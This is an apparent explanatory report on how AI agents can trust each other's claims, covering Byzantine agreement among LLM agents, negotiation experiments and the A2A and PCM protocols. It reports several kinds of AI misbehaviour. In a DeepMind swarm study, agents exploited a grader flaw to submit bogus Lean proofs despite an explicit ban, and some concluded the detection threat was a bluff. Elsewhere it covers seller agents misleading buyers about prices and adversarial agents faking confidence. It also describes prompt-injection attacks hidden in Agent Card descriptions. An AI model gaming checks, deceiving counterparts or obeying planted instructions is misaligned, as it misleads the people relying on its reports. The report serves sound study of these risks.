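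The tasks were school mathematics problems and questions that test whether a model can tell harmless requests from harmful ones. When all seven agents could talk to each other, the group correctly answered nine of ten mathematics problems and eight of ten safety questions. The safety result depended heavily on who could talk to whom, and fell to two of ten when the agents formed a chain.

The "malicious" agents, though, were not trying to deceive anyone. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o mini, and the only prompts printed in the paper are ordinary helpful-assistant prompts. The researchers picked the ten questions for each task so that the stronger model would do well and the weaker one badly. The seven agents still averaged 63% on the mathematics problems before exchanging any messages. Even if the honest agent answered every problem correctly,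 the six malicious agents must have averaged at least 57%, which is higher than agents trying to mislead the others would score.

Zheng and colleagues then built a method that gives more weight to confident agents. It measures confidence either by prompting the model for a number or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. When the method used the classifier and all agents were connected, accuracy averaged over the seven agents rose from 14% to 100%. That average includes the six malicious agents, so they must have switched from wrong answers to the right one.

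The two studies also set different kinds of task. An agent can solve a mathematics problem by itself, and if its working is sound, it can ignore six peers who disagree. In the number game, no answer is correct until the others adopt it, so an agent has nothing to check and depends entirely on what its peers do. The 3m + 1 bound applies to the second kind of task. Zheng and colleagues found that a competent agent can often resist wrong answers, but this does not show that language models are exempt from the bound.

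The result for batch 81 has something in common with each task. Like the mathematics problem, it has one true answer whatever the agents think. But a buying agent cannot determine by reasoning alone whether some cells caught fire in a laboratory. It can check documents for contradictions and signatures for validity, but otherwise it relies on what others report.

### Defences proposed in 2026

The confidence an agent reports is itself an unverified claim. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested Zheng and colleagues' method against an adversary that always reported full confidence in a wrong answer. One such adversary among seven fully connected agents reduced average accuracy on US mathematics competition problems from 61.9% to zero.

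In their alternative, the receiving agent judges each answer. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. It then scores its neighbours' answers, ignoring the confidence they claim. Of the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the worst, up to the number of bad neighbours it is guarding against. It revises its answer using those that remain, then repeats the process for several rounds. In the same test, accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 58.6%.

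The method also worked with a frontier model. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on another set of competition problems. The majority of the honest agents was right on 93% of problems with receiver-side scoring, compared with 10% with reported confidence. But each of the four had solved every problem alone before the discussion. Filtering reduced the harm the adversaries did, but the honest agents would have done better without any discussion. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the receiver's competence, since an overconfident agent will reject correct answers. They also tested only one kind of adversary.

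For tasks in which only agreement matters, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a much older remedy in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. Ordinary software filters the numbers an agent receives, removing the highest and lowest few before passing the rest to the language model. In theory, fifteen honest agents running a small Llama model should withstand seven adversaries. In one set of ten runs with two adversaries, they agreed once without the filter and every time with it. In another set with no adversaries, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100%.

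This was an easy test for the filter, because the adversaries had not been told about it and pushed towards the extremes of the range, which it removes. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could get past the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range. Still, if agents only need to record the same value, it makes sense to have conventional software run the agreement procedure and use the language model to supply the inputs.

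Xu and colleagues tried to certify agreement on meaning. In their protocol, a decision about a claim takes effect when enough agents sign the same verdict, and the certificate can also cover a summary of their reasons. While auditing the protocol, they found that two lying agents could control the verdict. Five honest agents judged the evidence for a claim insufficient, and three judged it supportive. The two liars sided with the three, which made a tie, and the protocol's published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the honest minority's verdict was fully certified. A four-line code change requiring a clear margin fixed this.

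Simulated attackers were harder to stop when they voted with the honest agents and cited only real evidence but corrupted the reasoning. The filter meant to remove explanations that differed too much from the rest let through 90% of the subtler attacks. The honest agents' explanations already differed from one another by more than the attackers needed to change theirs.

### Ten agents, four from one developer

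If the laboratory's result was false, the buyers' record would be false even if they all agreed on it. Lamport and colleagues note that in real machines a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their procedure can only ensure that every processor uses the same value.

The bound also depends on counting the possible liars correctly. Suppose ten agents keep a shared register of battery tests over a network with unpredictable delays. They can tolerate three liars, so each entry needs seven signatures. Any two groups of seven share at least four members. If there are at most three liars, at least one of those four is honest and will not sign both "batch 81 passed" and "batch 81 failed", so the register cannot contain both entries.

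Suppose that four of the ten agents come from the same developer, which has trained them to lie. While messages between the honest agents are delayed, the four can persuade three honest agents to sign "passed" and the other three to sign "failed". The four then sign both entries, giving each seven signatures. They can also block the register by refusing to sign, because the six honest agents cannot reach seven signatures alone.

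The four agents built by one developer can do similar damage without planning to. If each of the ten agents has a 5% chance of misreading a certain kind of certificate, and their errors are independent, four or more will misread it about once in a thousand times. If the four always make the same mistake, this happens about once in twenty times.

Thirteen agents would tolerate four liars, but expanding from ten agents to thirteen would not help if the three new agents came from the developer that had already supplied four. Giving each developer one vote would be safer. If the other six agents all have different developers, there would be seven votes, enough to tolerate two dishonest developers.

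Even models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was larger for models that shared a developer or base architecture. It was also larger for more accurate models, so reports from better agents may be less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

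Choosing models that differ from one another slightly reduces wrong majority answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable but less diverse groups on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the reduction was less than one wrong answer per hundred questions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing the agents that must approve a decision by how often their errors have coincided in the past, instead of only counting approvals. Past errors may reveal shared weaknesses, but a developer that wants its agents to lie on one important occasion can have them behave independently until then.

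Byzantine agreement doesn't protect against an error in a source that all the agents share. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) treats different models that read the same corrupted database as a single point of failure. Discussion may not expose the error either. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, discussion reliably led populations built on four of the eight models tested to agree confidently on false claims.

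### An exploit in a shared library

Google DeepMind encountered a version of this problem in 2026 when it set 100 agents to work together on mathematics. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes the experiment. The figures here come from two accounts of that paper, Clark's in the newsletter *Import AI 472* and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. All the agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they had a single developer.

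The agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They could use a message board, private messages and a shared library. An automatic grader checked each submission, and every proof it accepted went immediately into the library for the other agents to study. The instructions forbade cheating and said that any attempt would be detected.

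After about an hour the agents had solved 37 of the problems properly. Then one of them discovered that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a statement, so it could keep the text of a hard conjecture but change its meaning to something trivially true. Other agents opened the accepted files to learn from them, worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes the grader had accepted bogus solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

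| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs |

Each problem closed as soon as an agent submitted an accepted solution, so honest agents had fewer problems left to work on. One agent that turned to cheating concluded that the threat of detection was a bluff, since its peers had cheated without consequence. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour prompted by circumstances may be correlated across copies of a model. Here the correlation was only partial, since some copies of the same model cheated and others did not, even though they had the same rules.

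An agent that looked could easily detect the fraud. One whistleblower built a small test file, confirmed that the flaw was real and posted a warning on the public board. The agents that trusted the library were relying on the grader, which was wrong. A buyer who accepts an entry because it is in a shared register takes the same risk.

The whistleblowers could read every false proof but could not remove or formally dispute any. They sent their complaints to a feedback channel that they thought went to the organisers, but nobody read it until the run was over.

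## Buyer and seller agents: what unverified claims are worth

A buying agent that deals with a single seller has no other reports to compare with the seller's. If the seller sends only the sentence "battery batch 81 passed its safety test", the buying agent has to consider whether the seller would have sent the same sentence about a batch that failed.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists have mostly studied two extreme versions of this problem. In cheap talk, the seller can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. In a disclosure game, the seller can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Most real sales fall between the two, because the buyer can check some claims but not others. Several experiments in 2026 tested language models under these intermediate conditions.

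### Cheap talk

Suppose the quality of a batch is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the buyer wants to estimate it accurately. The seller knows the quality and wants the estimate to be 12 points too high, perhaps to get a somewhat larger order, but not one so large that the buyer sends half the cells back. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the seller in effect reports only which interval the quality falls in.

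The seller cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the buyer believed it, the seller would add 12, and if the buyer then subtracted 12, the seller would have a reason to add another 12. But the seller can credibly report which of two intervals the quality falls in. Suppose it says "low" when the quality is below 26 and "high" when it is above. The buyer's best estimates are then the midpoints, 13 and 63. A seller with a quality of exactly 26 wants the buyer to estimate 38, which is 25 points from both midpoints, so either word suits it equally well. Any seller below 26 does better with "low", and any above 26 does better with "high".

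More generally, put quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and write b for the seller's bias. Each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the lowest one therefore has length

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N,

and N intervals are possible only if this is above zero.

| How far the seller wants to push the estimate (out of 100) | Largest possible number of intervals |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
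| 4 points | 4 |
| 8 points | 3 |
| 12 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the message carries no information |

A battery seller often simply wants the buyer to rate the battery as highly as possible, whatever its quality. Unverified claims are then worthless to the buyer, since every seller would make any claim that raised the price.

By default, language models reveal more than this theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the role of the informed sender and told them their bias. The models mostly announced the true value plus the bias. When the bias was 1 point, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.2 points of that sum. A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true value, so the exaggeration gained the senders nothing. On a scale from 0 for no information to 1 for full information, their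 messages scored 0.82 at a bias of 12 points, where the theory predicts at most 0.18. Whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoff made almost no difference.

A buyer should not rely on this habit. When the prompt revealed how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. They could be strategically vague once given a hint, and a seller's developer could easily supply one. The buyer also has to know how large the bias is, and a rival company has no reason to publish it.

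### Disclosure and unraveling

Suppose the seller holds a test record that the buyer can verify. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if a seller can prove any true claim, the seller discloses all the evidence in equilibrium. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) calls this result unraveling.

Suppose again that quality is uniform from 0 to 100 and that the buyer pays the average quality it expects. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would pay 50. Sellers with quality above 50 would then show their records, and the buyer would pay the remaining silent sellers 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 would now show their records too, lowering the price for silent sellers to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on towards zero. In equilibrium, a seller at the threshold t earns t by showing its record and t/2 by staying silent, and is indifferent between the two. Only t = 0 satisfies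 t = t/2, so any silent seller must have the worst possible batch.

The buyer learns the truth here without asking for it or trusting the seller. But it has to trust whatever makes the record verifiable, and it has to know that the seller has a record.

Showing the record may also cost the seller some amount c. A seller at the threshold quality t earns t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, so t = 2c. With a cost of 3, sellers with a quality below 6 stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models costs that are private and vary between sellers, so the buyer cannot tell whether a silent seller has low quality or a high cost. Sellers disclose more when costs are lower and when the buyer is less certain about quality. Every seller may still disclose despite the costs, especially if extreme qualities are common.

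### Sellers that may have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings, because shareholders cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none. A seller can withhold a test result in the same way if sellers can prove what a test found but cannot prove that no test took place.

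Suppose that half of all sellers have no record and that quality is again uniform from 0 to 100. Sellers with a record show it if the quality is above t. Two kinds of seller are then silent:

- sellers without a record, who make up 1/2 of all sellers and have an average quality of 50;
- sellers hiding a record, who make up 1/2 × t/100 of all sellers and have an average quality of t/2.

The threshold equals the average quality of everyone who is silent, a condition that *The Kind of Silence* (2022) calls the Dye equation:

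t = (½ × 50 + ½ × t/100 × t/2) / (½ + ½ × t/100).

Multiplying out gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t = 100(√2 − 1) ≈ 41.4. About 41% of the sellers with a record hide it. The buyer pays them 41.4 for batches with an average quality of 20.7. It pays the same to honest sellers with no record, whose batches average 50, so they are underpaid because other sellers hide their records.

If a share p of sellers has no record, the same calculation gives t = 100√p/(1 + √p). The threshold is 24 when p is 10% and still 9 when p is 1%, so a few sellers who truly have no record allow many more to withhold theirs. A laboratory could remove the excuse of having no record by publishing a list of the batches it has tested, even without the results. Silence about a batch on the list would then count against the seller.

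Sellers can disclose more evidence when the buyer reads it imprecisely. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) adds noise to the market's reading of a disclosed figure and finds that the threshold for disclosure falls. A buyer that doubts its own reading moves its estimate towards the average of the sellers that disclose, which helps the weakest of them.

### MixTalk: a limited number of checks

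*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models the situation between the two extremes with a game called MixTalk. The sender sees 12 or 24 attributes of an item such as a used car, each with a value from 0 to 4. It chooses which ones to disclose, takes a small penalty for each, and adds a short written statement. The receiver can check half of the attributes, but it has only two to eight checks, each check carries a penalty, and some give unreliable answers. It then estimates every attribute. The receiver earns more for accuracy, while the sender wants some of the estimates to be right and others to be high. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round.

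The 30 variants combined the two sizes with five sets of rules and three stories (job applications, insurance claims and used cars). Five models played both roles, with 90 episodes for each pairing of sender and receiver. The table shows the results of the larger games.

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of its checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.68 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
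| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.35 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.89 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". The top four models fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1 mini was the worst in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a general rule. The last two columns suggest that the poor receivers lost because they spent too much on checks, since all five receivers were about equally accurate. Kimi K2's weakness as a receiver was therefore more that it overspent on checks than that it believed false claims. Telling Grok which claims the most successful receivers tended to check, and how many checks they used, cut its verification costs by up to 19% without making it less accurate.

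Senders gained only modestly from lying. GPT-4.1 mini almost never misstated an attribute, and its average payoff as a sender was 0.46, against 0.52 for the best senders. Kimi K2 did well with fabricated claims in the small games, but receivers caught it more often in the large ones. Gemini left out most attributes, and receivers assumed the worst about the missing ones, much as the theory of unraveling predicts. The prompts told every sender to maximise its payoff through persuasion, so the results do not show how often these models would lie without that instruction.

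The researchers then changed the rules for one pairing, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed the checks, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When they let the receiver see the true value of everything the sender disclosed, fabrication largely disappeared, but Grok misled the receiver by disclosing only the favourable attributes. The receiver was still most accurate under full checking and least accurate with none. This comparison covers a single pairing, and the version without checks also made claims free, which may account for some of the extra fabrication.

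### Lies about price

MixTalk is about the quality of goods, while *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies lies about price. These are harder to check because only the seller knows the least it would accept. The agents haggled over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time, and they had a deal once the buyer's price reached the seller's. The most the buyer would pay was always above the least the seller would accept, so a deal could always benefit both.

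The researchers compared four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each knew its own limit and only a range for the other's. They tested two Claude models, two GPT models and a small Qwen model, with 80 trials per condition and the same model on both sides. A GPT-5.2 judge that saw both limits scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), and credulity from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting).

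In the two conditions where only one agent knew both limits, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, which corresponds to misleading claims that are not quite lies. The uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity. One seller, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent, could profitably sell its loaf of bread for $1.32 but said that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time". It later said it could not go below $2.30, and the buyer paid that price.

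With all five models, the better-informed agent took the smaller share of the gain, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. The figures below are averages over the five models, and they do not add up to 100% where some negotiations failed.

| Who knew the other's limit | Buyer's share of the gain | Seller's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 54% | 46% |
| Only the seller | 65% | 34% |
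| Only the buyer | 34% | 65% |
| Neither | 48% | 52% |

The opening offers explain much of this. About two-thirds of the uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit, compared with 5% to 7% of the agents that knew that limit. The uninformed agents made larger concessions afterwards but still finished ahead. The informed agents knew that a deal was possible and settled for less than they could have had. When the researchers had agents exchange only prices, without messages, GPT-5.2's uninformed agents still did better, so the advantage came mainly from the offers.

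This is weak evidence that liars generally fail. The theoretical prediction assumes slightly different bargaining rules, each model played only against itself, and an older Qwen model did not show the effect. The informed agents also had an advantage they did not use.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the older model Qwen3-8B with a reward only for profit. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method. Their honesty scores fell by 0.44 or 0.72, although deception was not part of the reward. In the more extreme case, the average price was slightly above the most the goods were worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyer lost money. The trained sellers also lost some deals. Trained buyers moved the price in their own favour by about 45% of the gain, and their honesty scores fell by about 0.35. Removing the messages eliminated almost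 all of the trained buyers' price advantage under one training method but made no difference under the other.

This evidence comes from one small model, trained with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. But a company that trains its purchasing agent to save money is doing much the same thing, even if it intends no deceit.

### What the honesty scores can support

The study measured prices directly but relied on one model to judge honesty, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second model, GLM 5.2, score all 11,760 trials behind the paper's honesty figures. The two judges' average honesty scores ranked the sixteen experiments in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. The finding that training for profit reduced honesty therefore does not depend on the choice of judge.

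Individual scores are much less reliable. On a sample of 640 trials, GPT-5.2 gave 3% of its seller ratings the lowest score, for outright lies, while Claude Fable 5 gave that score to 25%. One of the researchers rated 20 trials by hand, and GPT-5.2 matched these ratings exactly only 27% of the time. That figure understates typical agreement, because the model judges had disagreed on 15 of the 20 trials. Even so, a score of 1.1 cannot show how often agents lied, and a marketplace should not fine a seller based on one such rating. The credulity scores are even less reliable. GLM 5.2 rated the uninformed buyers of three models as slightly sceptical, while GPT-5.2 had rated them as slightly trusting.

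*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has a similar limitation. In its supply-chain negotiations, buyers avoided revealing their type in nearly half of their turns, which suggests that withholding is common. But a language model labeled the turns, and the paper treats those labels as exploratory.

### When more information costs trades

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including several of the year's strongest. The agents bargained over single goods, exchanged resources and bid in auctions. The researchers set every agent's true costs and values, so they could compare the agents' claims with the facts without asking a judge.

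In one negotiation, a seller running Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.4, and a buyer running GPT-5.1 valued the goods at 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, 25 and 26, and each time the seller replied that its cost was higher. Before rejecting 25, the seller had calculated in its private notes that this price would earn it 2.6. The buyer concluded in its own notes that the seller's cost was probably above 25, and the sale fell through. Both would have gained at a price of 26. The study gives this negotiation as an illustration and does not count how often such claims occurred.

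Its main experiment tests what happens when agents receive true information about each other. In trades and auctions, "coarse" information is a ranking, such as which seller has the lowest cost, and "exact" information adds the figures.

| Setting and model | Share of possible gains achieved, coarse | Share achieved, exact |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
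| Resource trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Once they knew the exact figures, sellers asked for more above their costs, whichever model they ran, and nearly all the buyers bid further below their values, so many pairs that could have traded at a profit did not trade. In bargaining, exact information raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, but it also let whoever went first take most of the gain. Sellers got 98.7% of it when they went first and 17.4% when they responded. Exact figures were more useful in complicated trades. With ten kinds of resource to exchange, they improved the results of nine of the ten models.

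These figures concern what each side would pay or accept, which mainly affects how they divide the gain. A safety test affects whether the cells are worth buying. The battery seller should therefore want to prove that batch 81 passed, but it has good reason to keep its lowest price private. In the failed sale between Sonnet and GPT-5.1, proving that some price would suit both might have been enough. The agents could also give their exact figures to a mediator, or to protected hardware that erases them if no deal follows.

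### Where partial checks help

A buyer can deter lies without checking every claim. Suppose a false claim earns the seller an extra $10,000 if unchecked and costs $90,000 in penalties if checked. Lying loses money on average once the chance of a check is above 10%. This works only if the seller cannot predict which claims the buyer will check and cannot escape the penalty by trading under a new name. Checks are even more valuable if the product's attributes are related. In MixTalk, the quality of a car's service records was evidence about its reliability, which the buyer could not check directly.

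Checks are much less useful if the seller chooses what the buyer can check. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose it. Suppose a bad battery batch passes a test half the time, and the seller can have the test run five times and show only the best result. About 97% of bad batches will then get at least one genuine pass, so the certificate is almost no evidence that the batch is good. Cryptographic evidence that the certificate is authentic would not help. The buyer needs to know how many tests the laboratory ran, which the laboratory could establish by registering each test before it starts.

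A check can also cover the wrong part of the transaction. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which an expert, like a car mechanic, knows better than the customer what work is needed. Making it impossible to overcharge did not fundamentally change these markets, since the experts could still do too much work or too little. In theory, customers can infer from an expert's profit margins whether it has a reason to cheat. The customer agents didn't do this and insisted on low prices instead.

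A seller can make a claim informative, even if the buyer can't check it, by staking money on it. In the theoretical part of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers' announcements carry no information, but a visible warrant that penalizes the seller if the claim proves false separates honest sellers from deceptive ones. This works only if someone can later establish that the claim was false and buyers pay attention to the warrant.

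Buyers may also fail to make consistent use of the information they have. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market with twelve used-car sellers, some secretly controlled by one deceptive owner. Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputation scores, while deceptive sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Frontier models acting as buyers could see these scores but did not use them systematically. When nine of the twelve sellers were deceptive, they took 10% to 17% of the revenue, which was far below their 75% share of the sellers but still a good return on false claims. In a market with six deceptive sellers, adding a set of sceptical checks to the buying agents cut the deceptive sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30%.

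## Agent2Agent and Proof-Carrying Messages: identity compared with evidence

In most of these experiments, the researchers' own software carried the messages and identified the agents. Agents from different companies need an agreed way to find each other and communicate, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for this. A2A helps a buying agent establish which system it is dealing with, but not whether that system's claims are true. Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol from October 2026, attaches evidence to the claims.

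### One exchange, from discovery to result

Suppose the buying agent wants to ask about batch 81. It knows the manufacturer's web domain and finds a file called the Agent Card at a fixed path on that domain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the card as a description of an agent's identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. The card may also carry a digital signature.

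*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for programmers, describes the rest of the exchange. The card lists one or more interfaces in order of preference, and the buyer's software uses the first one it supports. It sends the question with a credential, such as an access token. For a simple question, the seller's server can reply at once. Otherwise it opens a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". The task can pause while the selling agent waits for more input or authorization. Finally, the server returns an artifact, here the line "battery batch 81 passed its safety test", and marks the task as completed.

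| Step | What it establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the card over an encrypted connection | Whoever controls the domain served this card | Whether that is the real manufacturer |
| Check the card's signature | Nobody has changed the card since the key's owner signed it | Whether the key's owner deserves trust |
| Send the question with a credential | The seller learns that the caller holds a valid credential | What the caller's company has authorized it to do |
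| Follow the task | The server reports progress | Whether any work took place |
| Receive the artifact | The answer came from the server the buyer contacted | Whether batch 81 passed |

Before signing a card, the software puts the card's fields in a fixed order and removes stray spaces so that signer and checker compute the same hash. A valid signature protects the card from tampering, but Ghumare stresses that the buyer must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. An impostor can sign its own card with its own key, and the signature can include the address of a key file on the impostor's site. The buyer therefore needs a list of acceptable keys, called a trust anchor, from another source, and A2A has no standard registry to supply it.

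Ghumare also describes two attacks that use the card. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, or can fill a card's descriptions with instructions aimed at the buyer's language model. Requiring the real manufacturer's signature exposes the altered copy but does not protect against instructions that the manufacturer wrote. Many buyers may not check signatures, because both signing and checking are optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of one agent framework, describes them as independent settings that a company has to turn on.

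The credential has limits too. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* warns companies not to treat what a card advertises as proof that a caller has permission to act. Each server has to apply its own rules to decide what a caller may do.

The answer about batch 81 has weaker protection than the card. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that A2A leaves messages, tasks and artifacts unsigned. Encryption keeps outsiders from altering the answer while the connection is open. Afterwards, the buyer holds text that it could have typed itself, so a court or marketplace has no reason to accept it as the seller's. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, the main internet standards body, identifies the same gap in existing agent protocols. They authenticate the caller but leave no evidence that would prevent it from later denying what it asserted.

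### Governance and adoption

Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and five months later the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. The Agentic AI Foundation also oversees the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

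According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations backed the protocol by late August. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built it into their cloud services, and companies were running it in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms. These are the project's own figures, and backing a standard does not commit a company to using it. Not all users run the current version, which changed the format of every message.

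### What Eon had to add

The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes the experience of Eon, a cloud data company whose assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a customer's business data. About twenty specialist agents work inside Buzz. Eon had to run two others separately, and it also wanted to let customers plug in agents whose code it would never see. It connected all of these through A2A, and in August 2026 it was still using version 0.3.

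Eon first had to add the identity of the person asking, because "active customer" can mean different things to different teams. A2A has no dedicated field for this, so the remote agent would otherwise receive only a request from Buzz. Eon's engineers put the user's name into a field that groups related messages. This works because Eon controls both ends. Under version 1.0, senders should not do this unless they know how the other side will process that field.

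The larger gap was provenance, a record of where an answer came from. A reply such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" gives a second person nothing to check. Eon wrote an extension to the protocol that sends information about the data along with the text. Another company's agent would need to know the format in advance because there is no registry where it could look it up.

Eon would choose A2A again because it made separate agents easy to connect. Eon's extension helps honest agents explain their answers, but a dishonest seller could falsify the provenance as well as the answer, since it writes both.

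### Payment mandates: authority without truth

A2A also leaves payment to other protocols. Two of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, use signed mandates, which are credentials that record who authorized a purchase, within what limits, and when the authorization expires.

Suppose the buyer's finance director signs a mandate that lets the buying agent spend up to $150,000 on battery cells before Friday. The selling agent can check the signature, the limit and the expiry date, and confirm that the agent presenting it holds the right key. This protects the buyer's company from an agent that overspends and the seller from an order the company later disowns.

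The mandate would be just as valid if batch 81 had failed its test. It shows whether somebody authorized the purchase, which Ghosh contrasts with whether an agent did what it claims to have done. The finance director presumably wanted safe cells, but signed before seeing any evidence about them.

### The refund example

Ghosh introduces PCM with an example in which agent A asks agent B to refund a customer $120 on order 81. A makes three claims: that a person called Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund software has passed its tests, and that A has fetched the order from the shop's server.

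Under A2A, B has only A's word for all three claims. A may be lying, following instructions that somebody hid in a web page, or treating a failed tool call as a success. If A signed the claims with its own key, it could still be signing lies or mistakes. PCM therefore gives A no key and has other services write the evidence.

1. Before A uses a tool, it asks the attesting signer, a separate service that A cannot control. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision.
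2. For important calls, another service, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If A runs the tool itself, the signer records the result as A's own report.
3. When A writes to B, it attaches the records that support its claims. The signer adds the time and a one-time number, and signs the whole message as coming from A.
4. B checks everything against public keys that it chose beforehand. It does not need to contact A or the signer.

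The attesting signer here can be an ordinary program without special hardware, provided that A cannot read its keys or write to its log.

Whether a report comes from A or from the executor matters more than the signatures. The signer records and signs A's report that the tests passed, but B treats the pass as proven only if the executor ran the tests and recorded the result. The signer labels each record by the identity of the service that reported it, so A can't change the label by writing "independently recorded" in its report.

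### The log and the inclusion proof

The signer keeps its records in a Merkle log, an append-only list that lets anyone holding a short summary check whether a record is in it. To build the summary, the signer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. With four records, whose hashes are r₁ to r₄, the calculation is

hᵢ = SHA-256(0 ‖ rᵢ)

root = SHA-256(1 ‖ SHA-256(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ SHA-256(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)).

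The symbol ‖ means that one string follows another. The leading 0 or 1 keeps anyone from passing off an intermediate value as a record. The signer signs the root and the number of records to produce a checkpoint.

To prove that the third record is in the log, A sends the record, the value h₄ and the combined hash of h₁ and h₂. B recomputes the root from these and compares it with the checkpoint. If A has changed even one digit of the record, the roots differ. An inclusion proof like this needs about log₂ n hashes for n records, so twenty are enough for a log of a million. The log in Ghosh's refund held nine records, and each proof took four hashes.

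B sees only the records that A sends. The log can also hide what A sent to a tool, such as a customer's details, by storing a keyed hash instead of the text. A can then reveal the text of a single call, and B can check it against the stored hash.

### Three verdicts

B marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven if a record written by someone other than A establishes it, unproven if it rests on A's word or B cannot tell, and failed if it is malformed or the evidence does not support it. B rejects the message if any claim fails, the signature is bad, the message is a replay, or the request goes beyond what Alice allowed. If nothing has failed but a claim remains unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and B should treat that claim as A's testimony.

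| What A sends | Verdict | Reason |
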